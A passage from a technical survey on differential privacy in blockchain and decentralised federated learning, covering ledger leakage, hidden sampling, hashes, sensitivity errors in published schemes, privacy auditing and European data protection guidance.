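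Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, reply that this comparison assumes an honest server, although the lack of a trusted server is a main reason to decentralise. Without secure aggregation, a curious server sees every update, while a peer sees only those of its neighbours. The paper proves that, in this setting, a peer on average gains no more information about a gradient than the server does. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar result for another family of training methods, but the privacy advantage of decentralising is clear for deep networks and not for simpler models.

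Much of the disagreement is about whom to compare a peer with, which hardly matters on a ledger of raw updates. Ji and colleagues proved that a peer and a curious server learn the same amount when every user is connected to every other. In their tests with ten clients, image reconstructions improved as they added connections, and came close to the server's in quality once the network was complete. Anyone who can read every update on a ledger is in the same position as a peer in a complete network, so if 100 clients replace a server with such a ledger, at least 100 parties could try to reconstruct training data instead of one.

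Secure aggregation among neighbours doesn't necessarily restore privacy. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attacker who controls two users with the same neighbours, except that only one is connected to the victim. Each receives only a sum, but the difference between the two sums is the victim's update. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, extended this to the harder case where colluding users receive several weighted sums and know neither the updates nor the weights. They treated this as a version of the hidden subset sum problem from cryptography and solved it with lattice reduction, a method for finding short combinations of long vectors. In tests with images, tables and text, this recovered honest users' first-round updates, which could then be used in reconstruction attacks. The attack needs a sparse network and exact sums without noise.

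If a ledger publishes one sum over all clients in each round, an attacker has no other sum to compare it with, but publishing sums for overlapping groups may give every reader what Pasquini's attacker needed two accounts to get. Suppose the ledger shows the sum of all 100 clients and the sum of all except Alice's hospital, and each client uses the same noise share of 1 in both. Each sum seems to carry noise of about 10, but subtracting the second from the first leaves the hospital's update with noise of only 1, so after 100 rounds μ is 10. If the clients drew fresh noise for each sum, the second sum would reveal nothing about the hospital, and its μ would stay at 1. The other 99 clients would have released their data twice in every round, so their μ would rise to 1.41.

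## What must stay secret for the privacy accounting to hold?

Attackers can defeat a privacy guarantee without learning any of the noise. Many training systems have a small ε because outsiders can't tell which records or clients took part in which round, but a ledger often shows this. Ledgers may also hold scores, file hashes and other values that clients computed from the same private data but the accounting leaves out.

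### Hidden sampling

DP-SGD draws a random sample of records at each step. An attacker who doesn't know whether the sample included Alice's record learns less from the result, and this gain in privacy is called amplification by sampling.

Suppose the clipping norm C and the noise level σ are both 1. If the attacker knows that Alice's record was in the batch, the published sum along her gradient follows a bell curve centred at 1 instead of 0. A published value of 2 is then e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely with her data as without it. If her record instead enters each round with a probability of 1%, and the attacker can't tell which rounds include it, the sum follows the same curve in 99% of cases as it would without her. The ratio then falls to 0.99 + 0.01 × 4.5, or about 1.035.

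Over many rounds, losses this small add up to nearly the same trade-off curve as plain Gaussian noise. The matching μ depends on how far the ratio strays from 1. For a sampling rate q, the average squared distance is q²(e^(C²/σ²) − 1) per round, and summing over T rounds and taking the square root gives

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(C²/σ²) − 1))

For 10,000 rounds at 1%, this is 0.01 × 100 × √1.72, or about 1.3. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, and such approximations can understate the loss, but here the error is small. A numerical calculation from the exact moments of the loss gives ε of about 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.0 from the formula. An attacker with 10,000 equally likely candidates can pick the right one at most about 0.8% of the time.

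Alice's record enters about 100 of the 10,000 rounds. If the attacker knows which ones, the other 9,900 no longer protect her, and μ rises from 1.3 to √100, or 10, which leaves no useful limit on reconstruction. Bringing μ back to 1.3 would take 7.6 times as much noise.

If the ledger lists each round's contributors, every reader knows which clients were sampled. A network of 10,000 phones in which 1% join each round would then have to account for its noise as if there were no sampling. The 100 clients in the running example are unaffected because they all take part in every round, so their μ of 1 never relied on sampling.

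A client can hide which of its records it samples, even when its updates are public. Suppose a hospital draws 1% of its patients for each round, clips each patient's gradient to norm 1, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the sum before posting it. Readers see the hospital's name and its noisy update in all 10,000 rounds, but not which patients were in each batch, so μ for each patient is 1.3. This holds only if the hospital keeps its random draws secret. If the protocol derives the samples from a public random seed so that others can check the work, μ for each patient rises to 10.

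The number of records or clients in a batch also has to stay hidden. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, point out that the standard guarantees assume this, but a server that combines messages from many devices can count them. An attacker who knows how many other clients joined a round can tell from the count whether a particular client joined too. Adding noise to the counts and accounting for their privacy loss as a separate release is not enough, because the same random draw determines both the counts and the gradient sums.

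One remedy is to add a random number of dummy contributions, each a vector of zeros, to every batch. Devices can create the dummies themselves by flipping coins. In the settings that Feldman and colleagues tested, the extra privacy loss fell below 1% once the average number of dummies matched the standard deviation of the batch size. With 10,000 phones and 1% sampling, that is about ten dummies for a batch of about 100. But dummies must look like real contributions from unknown senders, so they can't restore the guarantee on a ledger where clients sign their entries.

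Secure aggregation can hide which phones were sampled, but all 10,000 phones then have to communicate in every round. Each phone posts a masked message, and those that weren't sampled send zeros, so a reader of the ledger can't tell which phones contributed data. Feldman and colleagues note that the difficulty of hiding samples has led some federated systems to use training methods that don't need sampling.

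### What attackers gain from knowing the sample

Hayes and colleagues adapted their reconstruction attack for training where the attacker can't see which examples each step uses. At a 2% sampling rate, most steps contain no signal from the target, so the adapted attack adds up only the best-matching 2% of a candidate's scores instead of all of them. It did much better than the original and came fairly close to the theoretical limit. An attacker who can read each round's contributors on a ledger doesn't need this workaround, because they can add up the scores from exactly the rounds that included the target.

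Balle and colleagues directly tested the effect of the random seed that determines how training shuffles the data into batches, though on finished MNIST models trained without noise. Their attacker learned to reconstruct a missing image from imitation models trained on stand-ins for it. When the attacker knew the seed, reconstruction worked even with small batches. Without the seed, success depended on the training settings, and a high learning rate made the attack harder.

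Balle and colleagues suspect that different batch orders lead the imitation models to different solutions, which provide little information about the real model. They still conclude that an attacker can make good reconstructions without the seed. So an unknown seed hinders this attack in some settings, but it provides no guarantee without noise.

Hiding the model's initial parameters mattered more. When the attacker didn't know them, the average squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.070, far above the 0.023 that separates a typical digit from its nearest neighbour in the data. Training five million imitation models did not help the attacker. Participants in a shared ledger can't rely on this protection, because they all need the starting model to train.

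### Shuffled batches

Many systems that report amplification by sampling don't use the Poisson sampling that the accounting assumes, in which each record enters each batch independently. Trainers usually shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order, because shuffling is faster with large datasets and modern hardware works best with fixed-size batches. According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), it has become common to train this way and report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given.

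With shuffling, a record appears exactly once in each pass over the data, so the batches are no longer independent. An attacker who can rule out the first 99 of 100 batches knows that Alice's record is in the last. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the true ε can be substantially larger than the reported one, particularly when the noise is small.

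In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) used auditing to measure the gap between claimed and actual privacy loss. They trained a model many times, replacing a target record with a blank one in some runs, and had an attacker guess which runs contained the target. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε. For an image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, this bound was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so only the first result contradicts the claim. Across recent private models, they found leakage up to four times the claimed level.

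Common shortcuts were worse. Fixing the batches first and then shuffling only their order gave an ε of at least 1.00, against a claimed 0.1. Annamalai and colleagues found this shortcut, or a similar one that shuffles only part of the data at a time, in 2.6% of public code repositories for ordinary training. They stress that many of the gaps appear only with small batches and strong attackers, but a differential privacy guarantee is supposed to hold in those cases too.

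On a ledger, keeping the order of the batches secret matters as much as the method of choosing them. Suppose a hospital makes 100 passes over its data, with 100 batches in each pass. If other participants learn the order, they know which 100 rounds used Alice's record, and the privacy loss μ is 10. If the order stays secret, 10 is only an upper limit, but the hospital needs an analysis that fits shuffling before it can claim the 1.3 that Poisson sampling would give.

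Random allocation, a newer method, places each record in a randomly chosen subset of the steps and allows much more precise privacy accounting. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives closed-form upper and lower bounds. For several passes, its bound guarantees near-perfect privacy only when the number of passes is much smaller than the square root of the number of rounds per pass, so far fewer than ten passes if each has 100 rounds. Random allocation also assumes that readers don't see the size of each batch.

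### Models that only the trainer sees

A trainer who publishes only the finished model may get another form of privacy amplification. After Alice's record affects the parameters in an early step, each later step adds fresh noise. If the training loss is well behaved, each later step also brings a run with her data closer to a run without it. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares the main analyses of this effect. In all of them, the bound on the privacy loss rises at first and then levels off, however long training continues.

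These results need assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy. Typically the loss must be convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. *It's Our Loss* (2024) shows that no such result can cover all loss functions. It constructs a loss function for which the final model leaks as much as the full series of steps would.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) concludes that in non-convex training, hiding the intermediate models gives no extra protection when the batch is large relative to the noise. When the batch is small relative to the noise, some protection seems to remain, but an early record's influence settles at a constant level instead of fading to zero as it does in the convex case.

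This disagreement doesn't affect a ledger that records every round, because its readers see all the intermediate models. Peer-to-peer amplification fails there for the same reason. Clients could keep the model encrypted until training ends, but then they'd have to train on encrypted parameters.

### Scores, sizes and hashes

Ledgers often record more than model updates, because participants want to check each other's work or share out rewards. Any figure a client computes from its private data is another output that the privacy guarantee has to cover. If a client posts its exact training loss, an attacker who knows all its records but one can compute the loss with each candidate for the missing record and see which ones match. A loss between 0 and 1 has about 10,000 possible values at four decimal places, so publishing it once could narrow 10,000 candidates to a handful.

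In *BlockFLow* (Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal, 2020), clients add Laplace noise to their models, encrypt them and exchange them over IPFS. Each client scores every other client's model on its own private data, ideally all of it, and sends the scores to a program on the public Ethereum blockchain. Clients first submit the scores in hidden form, so that nobody can copy them, and then reveal them. The program rewards clients by dividing up the participants' deposits according to the revealed scores.

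The scores are accuracies or similar measures, and the protocol adds no noise to them. With 100 clients and 100 rounds, each client would publish 9,900 exact results about its own data. A malicious participant can also choose the models that others score. Suppose it submits one model that predicts "healthy" for everybody and, in the next round, one that predicts "ill" only for patients with a rare combination of age, postcode and job. If a hospital has one such patient, its accuracy rises slightly if that patient is ill and falls slightly if the patient is healthy. Mugunthan and colleagues argue that differential privacy stops the other clients from learning anything about a client, even if they all collude. But their noise protects only the models, and the scores would need their own noise and privacy budget.

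Dataset sizes, such as those that BlockFL's miners check, are less dangerous. If the privacy unit is one record and neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing it, publishing an exact count breaks the guarantee. An attacker who knows of 999 patients and reads a count of 1,000 learns that there is one more. But the attacker learns nothing from the count about the extra record's contents, because any record would give the same total. The limit on reconstruction still holds if the designer defines neighbouring datasets by replacing a real record with a blank one.

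Publishing a hash of an update without noise removes the limit that noise places on an attacker. Suppose 100 clients publish only noisy sums, which cap an attacker's chance of identifying the true dataset among 10,000 candidates at 0.33%. To prove later that they didn't change anything, they also post a plain hash of each raw update. The attacker takes the public parameters for that round, computes the update each candidate dataset would have produced, hashes it and compares the result with the ledger. The true candidate's hash matches, and with a modern hash function a wrong candidate has a negligible chance of matching. The attacker doesn't need to reverse the hash. It doesn't need help from other clients either, because each hash covers only one client's update, so there are no other updates to subtract.

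The attack works only if the attacker can repeat the client's computation exactly. If the client picked its batches with a secret seed, the attacker has to try every possible seed for each candidate. Rounding can also differ between machines, and Balle and colleagues found that their graphics processors did not give identical results each time. Neither obstacle guarantees privacy, since the seed may be short and the attacker may be able to rent the same hardware. A hash of the noisy update is safe if the accounting already covers that update, because anyone who has the update can compute its hash.

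*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes close to this case. Clients train without added noise and demonstrate their models' accuracy on a shared test set with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The paper presents this as a way to avoid the accuracy loss from differential privacy. But in its design overview, each client also posts its local model's IPFS address, which is a hash of the file. If clients store the file unencrypted, anyone can download it. If they delete it, the address still allows the candidate test.

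Adding a long secret random number, called a salt, to the update before hashing prevents an attacker from testing guesses at the update against the hash, because the attacker would have to guess the salt as well. Cryptographic commitments need secret randomness for the same reason. Unless Biscotti's clients include secret random values in their commitments, a reader of the ledger can test guesses against them as easily as against a plain hash.

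### Repeated use and permanent records

A privacy budget has to cover every use of the same data. If the clients in the running example use the same data for 1,000 rounds instead of 100 at the same noise level, μ rises from 1 to √1,000 / 10, or 3.2, and the limit on reconstruction rises from 0.33% to about 29%. The result is the same for one long run or ten models of 100 rounds each, even if different groups run the rounds on different ledgers. Keeping the limit at 0.33% for 1,000 rounds would require raising the noise from 10 to 32.

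An organisation that has exceeded its privacy budget can at least delete old updates from an ordinary server before more people see them, but on a ledger it can only stop adding new ones. A hospital that joins a second project therefore has to count everything it published in the first, including updates to a model that nobody uses any more.

A permanent ledger threatens secrets protected by cryptography, because someone may eventually break the cryptography or leak the keys, though it does not weaken the noise itself. Suppose clients add noise of 1 each and post their updates to the ledger under the masks of secure aggregation. If an attacker later breaks the key exchange that produced the masks, the attacker sees each update with noise of only 1, and μ rises from 1 to 10. The same would happen if the attacker recovered the secret pairwise noise in DECOR. A client can also lose its protection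 if, for example, a former partner's old noise is exposed through a merger or a data breach. Clients should therefore delete their noise, seeds and salts as soon as the protocol no longer needs them.

### European guidance on blockchains

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which conflicts with a record that nobody can change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the European Economic Area, finalised its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026, after consulting on an April 2025 version. As a general rule, the guidelines advise against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles, and they state that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

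In its guidelines, the EDPB likewise concludes that a plain hash is generally not enough to protect personal data on a public chain, and that even a salted or keyed hash still counts as personal data. It recommends keeping the data itself off the chain and storing only a proof of its existence, such as a keyed hash or a commitment. If the commitment scheme is perfectly hiding, deleting the original data and the secret random value makes the entry on the chain useless. Encryption is weaker because any method may eventually fail if the chain lasts indefinitely, and the EDPB names quantum computers as one of the risks.

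Organisations should also prefer permissioned chains, where an authority decides who may read and write. They should not assume they may keep personal data for as long as the chain exists, and they have to plan for erasure from the start. If they have no technical way to delete personal data or make it anonymous when the retention period ends, they should not put it on the chain.

This advice is easier to follow in some of the designs above than in others. Clients can delete a salt, or a file that the ledger only points to, but other participants' copies must be deleted too. Noisy sums are harder to deal with because they are readable on the ledger and there is no key to destroy. A patient who withdraws can keep their record out of future rounds but can't remove its effect on past ones.

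Under the guidelines, such a ledger is therefore acceptable only if no one can identify a patient from the noisy sums by means reasonably likely to be used. Raw updates would be hard to defend because attackers can reconstruct records from them so well. For noisy sums, the answer probably depends on the total privacy loss, and a limit of 0.33% is much easier to defend than one of 29%. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on the same day. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), these add a test for whether someone can re-identify a person through inference. The consultation on that draft ran until 30 October 2026.

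## Where do sensitivity calculations for shared updates go wrong?

A client can keep every secret that the accounting requires and still add too little noise to its updates, because the noise has to match the sensitivity, which designers sometimes underestimate. If the true sensitivity is k times their figure, the true μ is k times what they report. In the running example, underestimating the sensitivity by a factor of two raises the limit on reconstruction from 0.33% to 4.3%. A factor of four raises it to 61%, and a factor of ten leaves no useful limit.

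### Dividing by the number of records

Wei, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed NbAFL ("noising before model aggregation") in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*. Each client trains a model on its own m records, clips the whole parameter vector to length C, adds Gaussian noise and uploads the result. They put the sensitivity to one record at 2C/m. By that formula, with 1,000 records and C = 1, replacing a record would move the parameters by at most 0.002.

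The sensitivity derivation for NbAFL starts from the parameters that minimise the loss over all m records and treats them as the average of m separate models, each of which fits a single record best. Replacing a record would then change one term of the average, and if no term is longer than C, the average would move by at most 2C/m. The first step fails because the model that best fits all records is generally not the average of the models that best fit each one. The 2C/m bound is also unjustified, because NbAFL clips only the finished vector, so the single-record models can have any length.

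The rule that sensitivity is at most 2C/n can fail even for a model with one parameter. Suppose a client fits y = wx by least squares to 1,000 records, all with x = 1 and y = 0. The best w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 0. If one record is replaced with x = 1,000 and y = 1,000, the sums become 1,000,000 and 1,000,999, so w becomes 0.999. Clipping at C = 1 changes neither value of w. The parameter has moved about 500 times as far as the 0.002 the rule permits. The average of the single-record models would have moved only from 0 to 0.001, because it gives every record the same weight, while the least-squares fit gives the new record a million times the weight of any other.

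NbAFL also penalises distance from the previous global model, but this hardly helps. With a previous w of 0, a loss of half the average squared error and a penalty coefficient of 1, w still moves to 0.998.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the textbook formula sets the standard deviation of the noise at 4.8 times the sensitivity, or about 0.0097 under the rule. The two datasets then produce values of w about 100 standard deviations apart, so a reader can tell from one published value which dataset the client used.

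The correct sensitivity is 2C, because two vectors of length at most C are at most 2C apart. *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* (2021) uses this value for a clipped gradient. For a client with 1,000 records, this value requires 1,000 times as much noise as the rule of Wei, Li and colleagues.

Their treatment of repeated uploads makes up for a little of this. They increase the noise in proportion to the number of a client's uploads an attacker sees, although μ grows only with the square root of that number. They expect an attacker to see few uploads, because they consider uploads safer than the server's broadcasts, but a ledger that shows every update exposes them all. Over 100 rounds, the extra noise makes μ a tenth of what it would be if the noise grew only with the square root. A client with 1,000 records that aims for ε = 1 would still have a μ of up to 21, when it needs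 0.27.

Later papers repeated the rule. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning* (2024) derives it in the same way for clipped model parameters. *AnoFel* (2023) applies it to gradients that clients share after one pass over their data. Dividing by m would be correct if each client computed every record's gradient at the same parameters, clipped each one separately, and averaged them. But *AnoFel* describes clipping the client's gradient, not each record's. The paper then lets clients reduce their noise further, because encryption hides everything except the aggregate.

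Mugunthan and colleagues divide by the number of records in BlockFLow for a better reason. Their clients train logistic regression, a simple classifier, and add Laplace noise of scale 2/(dαε) to its weights, where d is the number of records and α is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If every record has length at most 1, so does its gradient, and replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 2/d. The penalty's gradient grows by α with each unit of distance from zero, so the best weights can move by at most 2/(dα). In the least-squares example, the new record's gradient at w = 0 has length 1,000,000, so this argument gives no useful limit.

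BlockFLow bounds the Euclidean length of the change, but Laplace noise needs a bound on the sum of the absolute changes. If clients draw the noise separately for each weight, the true ε can be as much as the stated one multiplied by the square root of the number of weights, or ten times the stated one for a model with 100 weights.

### Clipping after averaging

In DP-SGD, the trainer clips each example's gradient to length C and then averages over a batch of B examples. Adding or removing one example moves this average by at most C/B, if the divisor is fixed. Some programs reverse the order. They divide each gradient by B, clip the result to C, add up the results and still set the noise for a sensitivity of C/B. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, set the two formulas side by side:

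correct: (1/B) · (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + …) + noise
flawed: clip(g₁/B) + clip(g₂/B) + … + noise

With B = 100 and C = 1, dividing by B shrinks a gradient of length 5 to 0.05 before clipping, so clipping doesn't change it. The gradient then moves the result by 0.05, five times the assumed 0.01. A gradient of length 100 moves it by 1, a hundred times the assumed value.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found a sensitivity error in the published code for Backpropagation Clipping. This training method limits each example's gradient by clipping both the input to each layer and the error signal passed back through it. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which Tramèr and colleagues put 30 times ahead of the state of the art. But the loss function already averaged over the batch of 4,096 examples, so the error signals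 had shrunk by that factor before the program clipped them. The program then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again.

To test the claim, Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the MNIST training set and another 100,000 on the same set plus one extra image, a digit with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Their attacker computed each finished model's loss on this image and answered "included" if the loss was below 2.64. It gave this answer for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. At ε = 0.21, an attacker with a false alarm rate of 0.174% can detect at most 0.22% of the models trained with the image, but this one detected 4.9%. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion.

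The true ε may be much higher still, because the attacker used a single number from each finished model, whereas readers of a ledger see the update from every round. The developers acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar bugs in earlier software.

They also suggest a check that doesn't require an attack. If one example can move the batch gradient by at most s, then the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B · s. In the example with B = 100, the assumed sensitivity of 0.01 limits the batch gradient to a length of 1. A batch of similar examples, each with a gradient of length 5, would have a batch gradient of length close to 5, which would expose the error.

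A full audit also takes little computation. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 with 99% confidence. Xiang and colleagues need only one training run. They create many artificial gradients, each with a single non-zero entry in a different position, include each with a probability of one half, and guess from the noisy gradients which ones were included. Their method detected the flawed formula at every claimed privacy level they tried, while an earlier single-run method detected it only when the claimed ε was small. A client could test its software this way before posting updates that it can't withdraw from the ledger.

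But passing an audit doesn't prove that a system is private. Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2023) make this point about their own testing library, *DP-Auditorium*, which searches for pairs of datasets that expose a violation. One such pair disproves a guarantee, but the search can miss it. For example, an audit of NbAFL on well-scaled data might never try a record like the one with x = 1,000.

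### Sensitivity measured on the data

Gradients usually shrink as training proceeds, so noise scaled to a fixed clipping bound C can seem larger than necessary in later rounds. In *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead set the sensitivity to the length of the longest clipped gradient in the current batch, so their system, Fed-αCDP, adds less noise as the gradients shrink. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) recommend the same rule in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* and argue that this length is closer to the actual sensitivity than C is.

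Sensitivity is a maximum over all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets, so a client gets it wrong when it uses the longest gradient in its own private batch. The amount of noise then reveals the length of that gradient. Suppose a client publishes a gradient with 7,850 entries and sets the standard deviation of its noise to ten times the longest gradient in the batch. Alice's gradient has length 1 and all the others are at most 0.1 long. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 with her record and at most 1 without it. A reader can estimate the standard deviation from the 7,850 entries to within about 0.8%, so a single update shows whether her record was in the batch. If the other gradients were all zero, the client would add no noise without her record, and no finite ε covers that case.

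The noise level can also help an attacker reconstruct the record. Suppose the attacker has 10,000 candidates for Alice's record, with gradient lengths spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1. If Alice's gradient is the longest in the batch, the attacker can use the noise level from a single round to rule out all but one or two in a hundred candidates. The parameters change in the next round, so the candidates' gradients have new lengths, and the attacker can rule out most of the remaining candidates.

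The published proof for Fed-αCDP doesn't close this gap because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and non-Gaussian noise, with density proportional to e^(−β‖u‖) for a noise vector u. Fed-αCDP also clips each layer's gradient to C separately. In a network with four layers, the whole gradient can have norm 2C, so the accounting has to treat each layer as a separate release, as Backpropagation Clipping does.

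Designers can reduce the noise over time without this leak if they fix a schedule before training. Fed-αCDP includes such schedules for the ratio of noise to sensitivity, and these are sound as long as the privacy accountant uses each round's actual ratio.

Another repair, private adaptive clipping, lets C follow the data but counts the privacy cost. In each round, every client also reports one bit, which is 1 if its update was no longer than the current C. The system adds noise to the sum of the bits and divides by the number of clients to get a noisy share p. Everyone then computes the next bound as, for example,

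C′ = C · e^(−0.2 · (p − 0.5))

If 80 of 100 clients were within the bound C and the noisy count is 85, C falls from 1 to 0.93. Over many rounds it settles near the median update length. Each new C depends only on noisy numbers that are already public, so by the post-processing property it reveals nothing more.

The noisy counts use some of the privacy budget. One client changes the count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 20 adds (1/20)² to μ² each round. To keep μ at 1 over 100 rounds, the designer has to raise the noise on the updates from 10C to about 11.5C.

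### Records that change one another's gradients

Clipping limits the length of a record's own gradient, but when a client takes several local steps, a record can also change the gradients of other records. Suppose a client with 1,000 records takes ten steps of size 1, clips every record's gradient to length 1, averages them in each step and publishes the total change. Replacing one record changes the first average by at most 0.002, but this also changes the model, so the other 999 records have different gradients in the second step. The later averages can therefore change by more than 0.002, and the total is not guaranteed to change by at most 0.02.

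The effect can be very large if the loss has a ridge. Suppose training starts on the ridge, at w = 0, and the other 999 records push w further from zero on whichever side it falls. The one remaining record then determines which side w moves to. If it moves w to 0.001 in the first step, the other nine steps carry w to about 9, and if it moves w to −0.001, they carry it to about −9. The published change therefore differs by about 18, which is 900 times the designer's figure. This case is extreme, but the guarantee has to cover extreme cases, and the loss of a neural network can have ridges.

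A client can deal with this by adding noise in every local step. Composition then accounts for the privacy loss across all the steps, and publishing the total is post-processing. Alternatively, the client can clip the total change to C and use a sensitivity of 2C for one record.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning*, prove a bound on the expected square of the sensitivity of several local steps, and they take a smaller bound as evidence of better privacy. Sensitivity is defined as a maximum, which an average can't replace because a few records may have a far larger effect than the rest. Their formal guarantee doesn't depend on this bound. It relies on clipping each client's total update to C, which gives a sensitivity of C/m for the average over a round, where m is the number of clients in the round, not the number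 of records. Dividing by m is correct because one client's data can't change another client's update in the same round.

Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, makes each record's gradient depend on the other records in the batch, because it rescales the values inside the network by the batch's mean and standard deviation. If four records have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the third becomes 0.45 after rescaling. If the fourth value is 100 instead, the third becomes −0.55. Changing one record can therefore change every gradient in the batch, and for a batch of 100 the sum of the clipped gradients can change by up to 200C instead of 2C. Batch normalisation also stores running averages of these means and variances in the model, which clients may publish without noise. Designers usually replace it with a method that rescales each record using only that record's own values. A hospital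 that standardises its patients' data before training also makes the records depend on each other, unless it uses fixed public figures for the mean and range.

Aggregation can link clients in a similar way. *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation* (2026) gives each client's clipped update a weight that depends on the other updates, so a change in one update can change every weight. The paper proves that the weighted average moves by at most 4C, with 2C from the changed update and 2C from the changed weights. A bound of 2C is enough, because the weights are not negative and add up to one, so every such average has length at most C and two of them can't be more than 2C apart.

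Even a sensitivity of 2C is large compared with that of a plain average of 100 clients, which moves by only 0.02C when one client's update changes. Estimating the sensitivity from the clients' actual updates in each round might give a smaller value, but the noise level would then leak information, as it does in Fed-αCDP.

### One person, several records

A sensitivity calculated correctly for one record may still give weak protection to a person with several. Suppose each record's gradient has a length of at most C, and a patient has ten records from ten visits to the same hospital. Removing the patient can change the sum of the gradients by as much as 10C. If the hospital's record-level guarantee has a μ of 1, the patient's μ is 10, and ε rises from 4.4 to about 92 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the ten gradients are at right angles, the sum changes by at most √10 C, or about 3.2C. But a patient's visits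 usually resemble one another, and the guarantee has to cover the case where all ten gradients point in the same direction.

The hospital can add up each patient's gradients and clip each total to C, which makes the patient the privacy unit. This requires reliable patient identifiers and doesn't cover the same patient's records at other hospitals. To cover those, the hospitals need either a shared identifier or a limit on how many of them may hold one patient's data, with enough noise for that number.

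Different people's records can also contain the same secret. Suppose five members of a family are patients at one hospital and share a rare genetic variant. The record-level guarantee holds for each person, because removing one record barely changes the sums. But the variant affects five records, so it can move the sums by up to 5C. With a record-level μ of 1, the limit on an attacker's chance of identifying the variant among 10,000 equally likely candidates rises from 0.33% to 90%. Removing one relative's record from the training data would hardly protect that person, because the other four records would still contain the variant.

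Designers usually can't calculate the right multiple of μ, because they rarely know which records depend on one another. An infection that spreads through a ward, for example, may link dozens of records. At most, designers can choose a group size k, state the guarantee as kμ and explain which groups it is meant to cover.

### Adding, removing or replacing a record

The sensitivity also depends on whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. Under the add-or-remove convention, *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) gives a sensitivity of C when the trainer clips each example's gradient and 2C when it clips only the gradient of the whole batch. Batch clipping gives 2C even without replacement because adding a single record can reverse the direction of the batch gradient.

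Sanjaya and colleagues describe batch clipping as a way to hide whether a client took part. If the noise is scaled to 2C, where C is the clipping norm, batch clipping also protects single records, because even replacing all of a client's data can change its clipped update by at most 2C.

*PRECAD* (2021) limits the effect of both a single record and a whole client. Each client clips the gradient of every sampled record to a maximum length R, adds up the clipped gradients and clips the sum to C. Clipping the sum can't increase the effect of one record, because shortening two vectors to the same maximum length never moves them further apart.

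The table gives the sensitivity of what one client with m records publishes after a single step. In the last column, a client that leaves contributes a vector of zeros.

| What the client publishes | Add or remove a record | Replace a record | Remove the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients, each clipped to C | C | 2C | mC |
| The same sum divided by a fixed m | C/m | 2C/m | C |
| One vector, clipped as a whole to C | 2C | 2C | C |
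| Gradients clipped to R, then their sum to C | R | 2R | C |

The last row assumes that C is at least as large as R.

The value in the second row holds only if the divisor is fixed. If the client divides by the number of records it used, adding a record also changes the divisor, and the new average can differ from the old one by 2C/(m + 1), almost twice that value. Abadi and colleagues avoid this in DP-SGD by dividing by the expected batch size, which doesn't depend on which records were sampled.

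### Noise generated by software

The proofs assume noise that can take any real value, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Xiang and colleagues mention that generating the noise can fail through weaknesses in floating-point arithmetic or through faulty random seeds.

Gaps between the values a noise generator can produce can reveal the true count. As an exaggerated example, suppose a generator can produce only multiples of 0.3. If the true count is 40, the published value may be 40.3 or 40.6, and if it is 41, the value may be 41.3 or 41.6. No value can come from both counts, so a reader can always tell them apart, however large the noise is. Real generators leave much smaller gaps, but some results may still be possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour.

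A common repair is to round the update to a fixed grid and add random whole multiples of the grid spacing. This also suits secure aggregation, which works with whole numbers. But rounding can make a clipped vector longer. With a grid spacing of 0.01, rounding changes each entry by up to 0.005, which can increase the length of an update with 7,850 entries by as much as 0.44. If the designer still uses a sensitivity of 1, μ may be up to 44% higher than reported. A finer grid fixes this for a small model, but an update with 11 million entries can gain up to 1.7 in length even at a spacing of 0.001. Clients therefore have to check the length again after rounding, or include the extra length in the sensitivity.

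If a client's program restarts with the same random seed before every round, it adds the same noise each time. Any reader of the ledger can then subtract one update from another, which cancels the noise and leaves the exact difference between the two updates before noise was added. The ledger keeps both updates available for as long as it exists.

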